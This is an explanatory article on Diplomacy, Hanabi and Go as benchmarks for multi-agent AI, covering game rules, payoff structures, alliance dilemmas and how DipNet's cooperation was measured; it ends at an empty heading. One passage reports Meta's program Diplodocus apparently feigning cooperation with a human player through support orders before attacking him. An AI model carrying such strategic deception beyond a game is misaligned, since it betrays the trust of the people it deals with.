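# Diplomacy, Hanabi and Go as tests of multi-agent AI

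## The three games and where the comparison comes from

Researchers use the tabletop games Diplomacy, Hanabi and Go to test how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems deal with other players. In Go, two players compete against each other. Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together for a shared score. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form alliances, keep or break their promises, and compete for a single victory. Several groups that built Diplomacy programs have argued, in one form or another, that the game tests cooperation and deception in ways that Hanabi and Go cannot.

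A benchmark is a standard task and scoring method that lets researchers compare systems built by different people in different years. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and asked researchers to report the average score over at least 1,000 games and the share of perfect games. Games make good benchmarks because their rules are exact and computers can run them quickly; a turn of Hanabi takes about a tenth of a millisecond. But a game can only test what its rules call for, so the case for Diplomacy has to start from its rules.

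### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player runs one of seven powers in Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, on land and at sea, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. Once those are taken, a player can gain centres only by capturing them from other players.

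Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players talk for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may go to another room in twos and threes and say whatever they like. Nothing they say or write to each other is binding. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at once. There are no dice, and the only luck is in the draw for who plays which power.

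One of the examples in the Diplomacy rulebook involves a lie. Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that the army will leave. Germany orders its army in Berlin into Prussia and its fleet in Kiel into Berlin behind it. The Russian army stays, so neither German unit can move that turn.

A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Otherwise, the survivors can agree to a draw and share it equally, though websites and tournaments sometimes divide it according to the number of centres each survivor holds. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 60% of the human games collected to train a program ended in draws, and that players often band together to stop a leader and force a draw.

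A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a lone unit can never push another out. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. Players can support foreign units as well as their own, without asking, and the other player cannot refuse. But the order has to name the exact move. If Austria supports a German army from Munich to Silesia and the army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. Players who want to help each other must therefore have the same move in mind.

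*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. France has armies in Paris and Marseille, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy, which borders Paris, Marseille and Munich, is empty.

1. France orders Paris to Burgundy. If the German army stays in Munich, the French army simply walks in.
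2. Suppose Germany also orders Munich to Burgundy. The strengths are one against one, so both armies bounce back and Burgundy stays empty.
3. Suppose France foresees this and orders Marseille to support the move from Paris. Now it is two against one, and France takes Burgundy.
4. Suppose Italy orders Piedmont to Marseille. The attack is too weak to dislodge the army there, but an attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even when the attack fails. Paris and Munich are back to one against one, and both bounce.

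Italy's army ends the turn where it began. The player who benefits is Germany, which could not have kept France out alone. Why would Italy bother? Perhaps it fears a strong France, or Germany has promised something in return. Since all the orders go down on paper at the same time, Germany has to take Italy's help on trust, and France has to guess whether it is coming. (Cutting support has one exception: an attack from the province at which the support is aimed has to dislodge the supporting unit, not merely disturb it.)

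Diplomacy players call their messages "press". In full-press games they write or talk to each other privately, in public-press games everyone sees every message, and in no-press games, also known as Gunboat, they send no messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that most full-press messages concern past and future moves, alliance terms, and news or gossip about third parties.

No-press players still communicate through their orders. Paquette and colleagues list some of the customs: a support order can propose an alliance, and an order to convoy a unit to Switzerland, which no unit can enter, proposes a draw. Such signals can also mislead. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), for *AI Finds A Way*, about a no-press game in which he played Austria and Meta's program Diplodocus played Italy. The program entered one of his home centres, then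 used several orders to support his units where they needed no support. He read this as an offer to work together and lowered his guard, and the program then launched a crippling attack. This is one player's reading, and the orders alone can't show whether the program was already planning the attack when it supported his units. Even so, the game shows that a player can be misled without any messages.

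### Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, starting at 1. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand but their own.

On each turn in Hanabi, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches. The rules require every hint to be true and complete. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and discarding a card or finishing a stack brings one back. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. At the end the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, or nothing if it has lost its third life.

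Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everybody the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good players make up the difference by inferring the reasons for each other's choices. A striking example is a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play in that order, the next white card the team needs is a 2, and the red stack is still empty. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Cara will take it for the white one and play it. Ben can see that this would be a mistake. The only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that Ben is holding the red 1, so he plays his newest card. It is the red 1, which allows Cara to play her red 2, so the team has played two cards using one hint.

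Hanabi players sometimes mislead each other, as Ann did when she used a true statement to give Cara a false belief. But they have no motive to leave a partner worse off, since all three players get the same score.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Both see the whole position at all times, and neither has allies to win over or messages to send. A move can still surprise people. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2016 match, the program AlphaGo played a move so odd that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

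| | Go | Hanabi | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 2 to 5 | 7 |
| Hidden from a player | Nothing | The player's own cards | Others' orders until all are revealed; others' private talks |
| Chance | None | Order of the deck | Only the draw for powers |
| Communication | None beyond the moves | Hints, which cost tokens, and moves | Free talk in full-press, orders alone in no-press |
| Result | A winner and a loser | One team score out of 25 | One winner at 18 centres, or a draw |

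### Policies, equilibria and self-play

In game theory and machine learning, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can include chance, and in Diplomacy it generally should, because if France always supported Burgundy from Marseille, Italy would learn to attack Marseille every time.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, finding an equilibrium solves nearly the whole problem. Bard and colleagues explain that an equilibrium policy guarantees a player a minimum result against any opponent, and that all equilibria are equally good.

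In Hanabi, an equilibrium guarantees much less, because a team can be in equilibrium and still play very badly. Suppose the players mean nothing by their hints and read nothing into anyone else's. No player gains by changing alone, because signalling is useless if teammates ignore it, and interpreting hints is useless if teammates aren't signalling.

Self-play means training or testing an agent against, or together with, copies of itself. When Meta AI (2022) announced its full-press program Cicero, it said that earlier programs for chess, Go and poker had learned by playing millions of games against their own copies. The company argued that cooperating with people also requires a model of what people actually do, which may differ from what a copy of the program would do in their place.

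### How researchers came to compare the games

Work on computer Diplomacy players goes back to the 1980s, long before anyone compared the game with Hanabi. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) rated Diplomacy above the board game Risk for studying coalitions, because each Diplomacy player has to rely on others for enough power to advance. It added that human players easily beat the computer opponents of the day.

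The comparison with Hanabi comes from Paquette and colleagues, who in 2019 trained DipNet to play no-press Diplomacy using more than 150,000 human games. They observed that most earlier benchmarks, including Go, poker and the video game StarCraft, did not focus on communication. They considered Hanabi the most similar to Diplomacy because it "involves both communication and action". In both games, players have to communicate through their moves. But they wrote that Hanabi players are all on the same side, while Diplomacy players join "ad hoc coalitions" that form and break down during the game. "Ad hoc" here means temporary, whereas Hanabi researchers use the term for playing with teammates one has never met but whose goal one shares.

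The original comparison takes up only a few sentences in a review of earlier work. Paquette and colleagues ran no experiment on Hanabi, and they were comparing it with the silent version of Diplomacy. Their contrast between the two games was about coalitions, although they wrote elsewhere in the paper that Diplomacy players can lie to and betray each other, and that without dice, players must put their faith in one another instead of in luck. Deception became part of the comparison later, based on the full game, in which players talk.

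Hanabi's advocates had made a similar case against earlier games. Bard and colleagues argued that an equilibrium policy is enough for an agent in Go, chess and two-player poker, while in Hanabi a policy's value depends critically on what the teammates are doing. Hanabi has hidden cards, as poker does, but it also has partners. Bard and colleagues also saw the ban on chat as an advantage, because cheap talk (messages that a player gives up nothing to send, that bind nobody and that cannot be verified) would spare an agent the work of inferring intentions from actions. Full-press Diplomacy consists largely of cheap talk, and its advocates regard that as its attraction. The two camps are mostly testing different skills rather than contradicting each other, which is a reason to be wary of ranking the games on a single scale.

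By 2020 the comparison had widened to include Go. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, wrote that earlier large-scale successes in games had been either purely competitive or purely cooperative, and that Diplomacy mixes the two. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) applies the same three-way division to the whole field. It places Go among the games of pure conflict, Hanabi among those of common interest, and the Diplomacy research under "alliance politics", where interests are mixed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting a particularly easy case because it avoids bargaining, deception and the problem of ensuring that commitments are kept. Shared motives do make that setting easier, but playing well can still be difficult. The learning programs that Bard and colleagues tested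 did worse than hand-written rules in most versions of Hanabi.

### The argument as five premises

Put together, these writings make an argument with five premises.

1. *Players' interests differ from game to game.* They are opposed in Go, identical in Hanabi, and partly shared in Diplomacy. The trouble is that Gray and colleagues themselves call Diplomacy zero-sum, as does *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of how people and language models negotiate. If that label is right, it is not obvious what the players have to cooperate about.

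2. *Coalitions shift during play.* A Hanabi team stays together from the first card to the last, and a Go player has nobody to team up with. A Diplomacy player has to choose allies, and to notice when an alliance has stopped being worth keeping. This is the difference that Paquette and colleagues originally pointed to.

3. *Partners cannot be ignored.* A Go program can play well without knowing anything about its opponent, but a Diplomacy program needs other players to go along with its plans. The premise separates Diplomacy from Go more clearly than it separates Diplomacy from Hanabi, where an agent also depends on its partners.

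4. *Lying can pay.* As Meta AI puts it in a summary of the rules, there are no binding agreements, "so players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal". In Hanabi a player who harms a teammate loses the same points, and in Go there is nobody to lie to in words. Whether lying pays often is another matter. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that it works only if a player does it sparingly, because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again.

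5. *Scores reveal all this.* Even if Diplomacy calls for every skill in the first four premises, it tests them only if players who have more of those skills get higher scores. A program might win by moving its units well and negotiating badly. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* notes that much of the work with language models emphasises how games end and leaves the negotiation itself comparatively unexplored. Someone could therefore accept everything the argument says about the game and still doubt that a Diplomacy score measures cooperation or deception.

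## Whether Diplomacy is zero-sum, and why the number of players matters

Researchers describe Diplomacy as both zero-sum and mixed-motive, sometimes in the same paper, and both labels are correct under the usual scoring. The seven players' scores always add up to the same total, which makes the game zero-sum, but it is also mixed-motive because any two players have some interests in common and others in conflict.

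### Four kinds of payoff

In a game with n players, the payoffs u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ are how much the final result is worth to each player.

- In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁ + u₂ = 0 whatever happens. Go fits if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.
- In a constant-sum game, u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ = c whatever happens, where c is some fixed number and n can be any size.
- In a common-payoff game, u₁ = u₂ = ... = uₙ whatever happens, as in Hanabi.
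- In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One way to make this exact is to require two players who both prefer some outcome x to another outcome y, but who disagree about which of two other outcomes is better.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs of the n players always add up to the same number, c. Subtracting c/n from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing any player's preferences, so most writers treat the two terms as the same.

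*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives an everyday example of mixed motives. Footballers on one team all want to win, so a player will pass to a teammate who has a better chance of scoring. If each player also gets a bonus for personal goals, they still want to win, but the player with the ball may shoot when a pass would be better. A game is called a social dilemma if individual incentives go directly against what is good for the group.

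The constant-sum condition concerns the total of all players' payoffs, while the mixed-motive condition concerns pairs of players. A two-player game can't meet both, because its only pair includes every player, but a game with three or more players can.

### The case for calling Diplomacy zero-sum

Diplomacy is constant-sum whether the survivors of a draw split the points equally or according to the centres they hold, because the total is the same as an outright winner would get. For example, when Paquette and colleagues trained a version of DipNet by self-play, they gave 34 points to an outright winner or divided 34 points among the survivors of a draw.

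In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) call the standard game zero-sum. The players' total score never changes, so one player can do better only if another does worse. This makes every outcome Pareto-efficient, including those that follow from terrible play. The seven players can never all gain by working together or all lose by failing to reach an agreement. This is a serious defect for researchers who want to measure cooperation that benefits everyone, and Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that players also earn points for centres they leave without units.

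The fixed total also means that the most obvious measure of cooperation, the sum of all players' payoffs, is the same in every game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* mentions an alternative, the payoff of the worst-off player. In Diplomacy, this ranges from zero if anyone wins outright to a seventh of the points if all seven players survive and share equally. But seven players who distrust each other and are too afraid to attack would also get the top score, so it measures equality better than cooperation.

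All this concerns the seven players as a group. In a footnote, Mukobi and colleagues accept that some of the players may be able to gain together at the others' expense. They object that there is no obvious way to turn such gains into a simple measure of cooperation. This is a fair objection to using Diplomacy as a benchmark, but it does not settle whether the players have reason to cooperate.

### How two players can both gain from a fixed total

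Suppose three powers are left and each one's payoff is the number of centres it holds at the end. Austria and Germany have 10 each and Russia has 14. Austria and Germany agree to attack Russia, and each takes two centres from it.

| | Austria | Germany | Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 14 | 34 |
| After | 12 | 12 | 10 | 34 |
| Change | +2 | +2 | −4 | 0 |

The total stays at 34, yet two of the three players, Austria and Germany, are better off. Their joint payoff is 34 minus Russia's share, so they can raise it by taking centres from Russia. If Austria and Germany were the only players, their joint payoff would always be 34, and any centre Austria gained would come from Germany.

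Austria and Germany remain rivals. Austria would rather divide their combined 24 centres 14 to 10 than 12 to 12, and Germany could also have joined Russia against Austria. Each pair of players can gain by cooperating but also has conflicting interests, so the game meets the definition of mixed-motive.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes how a game with many players can still be one of pure conflict, if it is made up of separate two-player contests and no player can interfere in anyone else's. Once a third player can interfere, some common interest appears. Diplomacy players routinely interfere in each other's fights, as when Italy's attack on Marseille decided the one between France and Germany over Burgundy. Anthony and colleagues therefore write that dealings between pairs of players "differ substantially from zero-sum", even in the silent version of the game.

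Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, measure how far the interests of each pair of powers agree in a given position. They simulate the next turn many times, with a trained policy choosing every power's moves, estimate how good each result is for each power, and calculate the correlation between each pair's values. A correlation near 1 means two powers tend to do well or badly together, and one near −1 means one tends to do well when the other does badly. In one of their examples, Austria attacks Venice while helping Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople, and the method identifies Austria and Italy as enemies.

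A little algebra shows what the number of players does to these correlations. In a constant-sum game the total never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total is the sum of the n players' variances plus the covariances between them. If every player's payoff has the same variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two players, then

nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² = 0, and so r = −1/(n − 1).

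With two players, r is −1 and they are complete opponents. With three it is −1/2, and with seven only −1/6. The powers in a real game of Diplomacy don't all have the same variance, so −1/6 is a rough guide. But with an average so close to zero, some pairs can easily have positive correlations.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's extra player

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that the zero-sum label can be made to fit any game at all. Take a game with n players and any payoffs, and add a dummy player who makes no moves and receives

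uₙ₊₁ = −(u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ).

Any n-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs. This changes nothing for the original players. For example, suppose two people each choose the number 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each wins half a point; otherwise each loses a point. Their interests are identical. Adding a dummy who loses one point when both choose 1 and wins two points otherwise makes this a three-player zero-sum game.

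The same trick works for Hanabi. If two players score 20, each of them gets 20 and the dummy gets −40. This makes two-player Hanabi a three-player zero-sum game without changing how people would play it. So when a game has three or more players, knowing that it is zero-sum isn't enough to tell whether it involves cooperation. The trick never turns a game with two active players into a two-player zero-sum game, because the dummy is a third player.

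Diplomacy's fixed total still makes some difference, because a player who loses from an alliance has armies and can negotiate to break it up. Russia, about to lose four centres, may offer Germany a better deal than Austria has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had to exclude the dummy, the fictitious player they added to make a game zero-sum, from the bargaining as well as the play, since their theory would otherwise have let it join coalitions. Hanabi has no opponent who could offer a player a better deal for leaving the team.

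### Alliance dilemmas

Even when two players would both gain from an alliance, each may be afraid to start it, or may hope to profit from the other's help without giving any. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this an alliance dilemma. Their definition begins with the standard one for a social dilemma between two players who can each cooperate or defect. Let R be the payoff to each if both cooperate and P the payoff to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

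- R > P, so both prefer cooperating together to defecting together;
- R > S, so cooperating together is better than being exploited; and
- either T > R, which gives a motive of greed, or P > S, which gives a motive of fear.

An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that two players face inside a larger zero-sum game once the other players' policies are fixed.

One of their examples is a game called Matching. Ann, Ben and Cara each choose red or blue, and one point is at stake. If one of them chooses differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. If all three choose the same colour, they get a third of a point each. Cara chooses red every time.

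| | Ben chooses blue | Ben chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses blue** | Ann ½, Ben ½, Cara 0 | Ann 0, Ben ½, Cara ½ |
| **Ann chooses red** | Ann ½, Ben 0, Cara ½ | Ann ⅓, Ben ⅓, Cara ⅓ |

Ann and Ben should both choose blue and shut Cara out. But if Ann chooses blue and Ben doesn't, Ann gets nothing, whereas red guarantees her at least a third. Here R is ½, P is ⅓, S is 0 and T is ½, so the dilemma comes from fear. When Hughes and colleagues had two simple learning programs play against a stubborn third player, both ended up choosing that player's colour and getting a third each, unless they started with the ideal policies.

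In a companion game, Odd One Out, the player who chooses differently wins the whole point, and the motive is greed. The two learners' best symmetrical plan against a stubborn opponent is for each to copy it three quarters of the time, which earns each learner ⅜ of a point on average. Instead they drifted towards never copying it, which made the opponent the odd one out every time and left the learners with nothing.

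To see how common such situations are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetrical three-player games with random payoffs and a constant total. In 54% of them, a stubborn player could put the other two in an alliance dilemma. This figure describes a family of very small games and is not an estimate for Diplomacy, but it shows that such dilemmas are easy to find even when the total is fixed.

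Hughes and colleagues also tried a longer game, Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, in their own colours. On each turn, a player must give a chip of their own colour to somebody else or throw it away. When nobody has chips of their own colour left, whoever has the most chips wins one point, or shares it if there is a tie. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get a third of a point each. Two players who swap chips can get half a point each, but whoever gives first may get nothing back.

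Three programs that learned independently soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way tie. The researchers then replaced one with a program that always copied the first player's actions. The first player learned to give, and the two shared the win. Independent learning therefore failed to produce reliable partners, even though a learner could cooperate with one.

A system of contracts did produce alliances. On each turn a player could name a partner, propose a move for that partner and promise a move in return. If two players made matching offers, both had to keep the bargain. Two programs with access to contracts consistently shut out a third without it. In a milder version, players could break a contract but lost a point if they had not carried it out within six time steps. Alliances still formed, though players gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. The researchers also had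 to push the programs into signing contracts at random during training, because inexperienced programs broke so many that they would have learned never to sign.

Diplomacy has no such contracts. An ally who breaks a promise faces only the punishment that other players can impose later in the game, so players still face the difficulty that the contracts removed.

### What a draw is worth

The example of Austria, Germany and Russia assumed that a player's payoff is the number of centres held. Under the current rulebook, survivors instead share a draw equally, which changes which players it is useful to help. The next table shows how three powers would share a total of 34 points per game.

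| Centres at the end | Draw shared equally | Draw shared by centres |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 14 | 11⅓ each | 10, 10, 14 |
| 12, 12, 10 | 11⅓ each | 12, 12, 10 |
| 17, 17, 0 | 17, 17, 0 | 17, 17, 0 |
| 18, 8, 8 | 34, 0, 0 | 34, 0, 0 |

If a draw is shared equally, Austria and Germany score the same at 12, 12 and 10 centres as at 10, 10 and 14. They still have a good reason to attack Russia when it holds 14, because it needs only four more centres to win. Suppose Russia has a 60% chance of winning and the game is otherwise a three-way draw. Austria and Germany can then each expect about 4.5 points. If they remove the danger, each can expect 11⅓. They therefore still have a common interest in stopping the leader, but only while the leader threatens to win.

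The two systems also differ in how much large powers gain from eliminating small ones. If three powers hold 17, 16 and 1 centres, and the power with 16 captures the last one, two powers remain with 17 each. With equal shares, a draw is then worth 17 points to each survivor instead of 11⅓, even though only one of them made the capture. With shares by centres, the capturing power gains one point and the other gains none. Equal shares therefore give large powers a strong joint motive to eliminate small ones before agreeing to a draw.

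Under either scoring system, two survivors with 17 centres each are in a delicate position, because either player can go from 17 points to 34 by taking one centre from their ally.

Other ways of scoring change the game further. If players treat draws as worthless, the points add up to 34 when someone wins and to zero when no one does, so the game is no longer constant-sum. The reward that Paquette and colleagues used in training wasn't strictly constant-sum either. They averaged the points at the end of the game with a running reward of +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each one lost. A power that takes an unowned centre early in the game therefore gains reward while no other power loses any. They then rated the trained programs by the order in which powers were eliminated and by the survivors' centres. This makes second place better than third, so a program trained to win or share draws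 is judged partly on its placing.

### Poker, team games and two-player Diplomacy

Six-player poker has more than two players and a fixed total of chips, but it does not test alliances the way Diplomacy does, because its rules and usual course of play remove most opportunities to form them. Two players could profit by working together against a third, so the rules forbid it. Anthony and colleagues add that players often fold early, until only two are left in the hand. They regard a program that beat human experts at many-player poker as a remarkable success, but in a game that reduces the effects of having many players.

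The video game Dota 2 has two teams of five. Teammates win or lose together, and whatever one team wins the other loses, so each player's interests agree completely with those of four teammates and conflict completely with those of five opponents. Hughes and colleagues point out that teammates have to coordinate but never have to decide whom to team up with. For most purposes this is a two-player zero-sum game in which each "player" is a group playing something like Hanabi. The footballers with personal bonuses differ because their interests conflict within the team.

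Two-player Diplomacy is a more direct test, because it changes the number of players but can keep the usual units, secret orders and supply centres. Paquette and colleagues mention maps for anything from 2 to 17 players. If two players share a fixed number of points, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in Go. Neither then has any reason to support the other's units, and no deal between them can raise both players' expected scores. The game would still differ from Go because the players would have to guess each other's orders.

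The important difference between Diplomacy and Go is the number of players, provided that the rules also let players help one another. Both games have a fixed total payoff, so calling Diplomacy mixed-motive and Go zero-sum obscures this difference. Diplomacy differs from Hanabi in its payoffs, because every gain in Diplomacy comes at another player's expense. Hanabi already allows up to five players, and adding two more would not give any of them a reason to betray the team, since they would still share every gain.

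## Alliances that form and dissolve

A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their moves for joint gain. In Diplomacy, a coalition lasts only while each member expects to do better inside it than outside. The members must also agree how to divide what they win.

### Allies and teammates

Allies in Diplomacy share a goal only temporarily, while Hanabi players always share one, even when they have to coordinate with strangers. Researchers call this coordination with strangers ad hoc teamwork.

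Suppose Ben plays Hanabi with Ann, a stranger, and she tells him that one of his cards is red. Some players would mean "play it" and others "don't throw it away". Ben has to work out which kind of player Ann is, but he doesn't have to wonder whether she is trying to mislead him.

Suppose that in Diplomacy, Germany offers to support a French army into Burgundy. France has to understand the offer, as Ben had to understand the hint, but it also has to decide whether Germany is sincere. Even if Germany is sincere, it may regret its help a year later, because a French army in Burgundy is next to Munich. What France learns about Germany can go out of date as soon as the board changes, because Germany's interests change with it, whereas Ben can keep using what he learns about Ann's habits for as long as they play together.

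A Diplomacy player among strangers must work out the other players' interests and interpret their signals. A program that fails to form alliances may therefore have misjudged those interests or misread those signals.

### The three-player majority game

The majority game is a simple model of why alliances shift. Ann, Ben and Cara have one point to share. Any two of them can agree on a division and shut out the third.

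Call their shares a, b and c, with a + b + c = 1. A division is stable if no pair could do better by leaving it. Since any pair can get the whole point between them, a stable division would have to satisfy

a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Each share appears twice in these three inequalities, so adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3. The shares would have to add up to at least 1½ points, but there is only one point. So for any division, some pair can do better. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core of a game, and in the majority game the core is empty.

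Even an equal split is unstable, because any two players can exclude the other and take half a point each instead of a third. The next table shows what may happen after Ann and Ben do that.

| Offer | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben agree to share equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cara offers Ben a better deal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ann offers Cara a better deal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben offers Ann a better deal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

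Each new deal benefits both partners, yet after three counter-offers the players are back where they started. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) describes the same worry about voting, that a society might keep changing its mind forever if a majority always prefers some other alternative.

Real players may stop sooner. If Ben sees that accepting Cara's 0.6 would give Ann a reason to outbid him, which could leave him with nothing, he may prefer to keep the half he has. Alliances can also form when the core is empty. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, Moldovanu (1992) studied equilibria that withstand deviations by groups as well as individuals, and showed that only a two-player coalition can form in a three-player game with an empty core. One player is left out, but the players' positions in the majority game are identical,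 so the rules don't determine which one.

The result would be different if one player were indispensable. If no pair could win the point without Ann, the condition on Ben and Cara would disappear. The only stable division would then give Ann the whole point, because Ben and Cara would keep underbidding each other to be her partner.

### Coalitions on the Diplomacy map

Three Diplomacy powers of about equal size are in much the same position as Ann, Ben and Cara. Any two can usually overrun the third, and the third can try to win one of them over with an offer. But the map makes some partners much more useful than others. A country can support only moves into provinces that its own units could reach, so England can do little for Turkey in the opening.

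In human games that Turkey won outright, its neighbour Austria survived only 9% of the time, while distant England survived 78% of the time, according to figures that Paquette and colleagues collected. When England won, its neighbour Germany survived in 16% of games and Turkey in 80%. The figures don't show who had allied with whom, but they suggest that a winner's neighbours bear most of the losses. Powers at opposite ends of the map therefore have little to fight over at first, while neighbours have the most to gain from working together and the most to fear from each other.

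In the most familiar kind of coalition, two powers jointly attack a third. Each power's units support the other's or tie down defenders.

Other coalitions form to stop a leader. Suppose Russia holds 16 centres, and Austria, Germany and Turkey hold six each. All three want to hold Russia back, but each would prefer the others to do it, because a unit that guards the Russian border can't take centres elsewhere. Once they push Russia back to 12, the immediate threat is over, and Germany's centres may be the easiest for Austria to take because Germany's armies are still deployed against Russia.

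Betrayal depends on a similar calculation. Suppose Turkey has a 25% chance of winning if it stays allied with Austria. Seizing two Austrian centres this turn raises that chance to 35% if Austria cannot hit back, but lowers it to 15% if Austria can. If p is the probability that Austria can hit back, betrayal gives Turkey a chance of 35 − 20p per cent, which is better than 25% when p is less than one half.

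Early in the game, Austria can help Turkey win centres from Russia or Italy. If Turkey betrays it, Austria has many units, other players to complain to, and years in which to take revenge. Later, Austria may have little left to offer or fight with, so Turkey may have a good reason to break its next promise even after keeping every one for ten game years. An ally's good record is therefore weaker evidence of future loyalty than it looks, unless the ally still benefits from keeping its promises.

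### How DipNet's authors counted cooperation

Paquette and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this kind of cooperation on a large scale. Their dataset contained 156,468 human games: 105,266 with private messages, 33,279 with no messages, 1,290 with public messages only, and 16,633 on other maps. It did not include the messages, so the researchers had to look for cooperation in the orders.

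The researchers first trained a supervised, or imitation, version of DipNet to predict human players' orders. The program takes in the current position and the orders from the previous movement phase, which help it infer who is friendly with whom. It then chooses an order for one unit at a time, so that later orders can fit in with earlier ones. For the self-play version, the researchers started from the imitation version, let it control all seven powers, and adjusted it over about 20,000 updates to earn more reward.

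To compare how people and programs cooperate, Paquette and colleagues counted cross-power supports, meaning orders that support another player's unit. They calculated two ratios:

cross-power support ratio = cross-power supports ÷ all supports

effective ratio = effective cross-power supports ÷ cross-power supports

A cross-power support is effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The programs' figures come from 1,000 games per version, with the same version playing all seven powers. The last column, the product of the two ratios, shows how many of every 1,000 support orders made a difference to another player.

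| Players | Cross-power support ratio | Effective ratio | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Humans, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| Humans, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |
| DipNet without sight of the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 1 |

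Diplomacy players who could exchange private messages supported each other about as often as players who could not, but their support was three times as likely to matter. This makes sense, because naming the right move in a support order is much easier after discussing it. Paquette and colleagues took this as evidence that talking makes cooperation more effective. But they compared different games played by different people, and players who enjoy alliances may be more likely to choose the version with messages.

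After self-play, the program supported other powers slightly more often, but the share of that support that mattered fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. The two versions had similar ratings when they played in mixed groups of players, 28.1 for imitation and 27.4 for self-play, on a scale where the best earlier program scored 24.5. The ratings alone do not reveal that the self-play version cooperated about half as effectively.

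The table also shows why both ratios are necessary. The imitation version has a higher effective ratio than silent human players, but it supports other powers only half as often, so it gives slightly less useful help overall. The version that could not see the board supported foreign units more often than any other program, but almost none of that support was useful. When Paquette and colleagues let the program see the board but not the previous orders, its effective ratio fell from 10.2% to 7.5%. This suggests that knowing what other players did last turn helps a program give useful support.

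The two ratios together still miss much of what allies do for each other. Two neighbours who agree to keep their armies away from a shared border may issue no cross-power supports. The ratios would also have missed Italy's attack on Marseille in the earlier example, because Italy helped Germany with a move order. A support order that serves as a deterrent or an offer of friendship counts as ineffective if it doesn't affect that turn's outcome. And if a player promises support and doesn't send it, there is no order to count, even though the broken promise may be the most important event of the game.

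Effective support isn't always friendly, either. Turkey may support an Austrian attack on Russia only because it wants both of them to lose units there. Orner and colleagues calculate correlations between two powers' prospects, which can reveal common interests that have not yet led to any support. But they caution that a correlation can be read as friendliness only if one player's actions can affect the other's result. The correlation shows whether two powers have a reason to cooperate, not whether they have agreed to.

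### Programs that negotiate contracts

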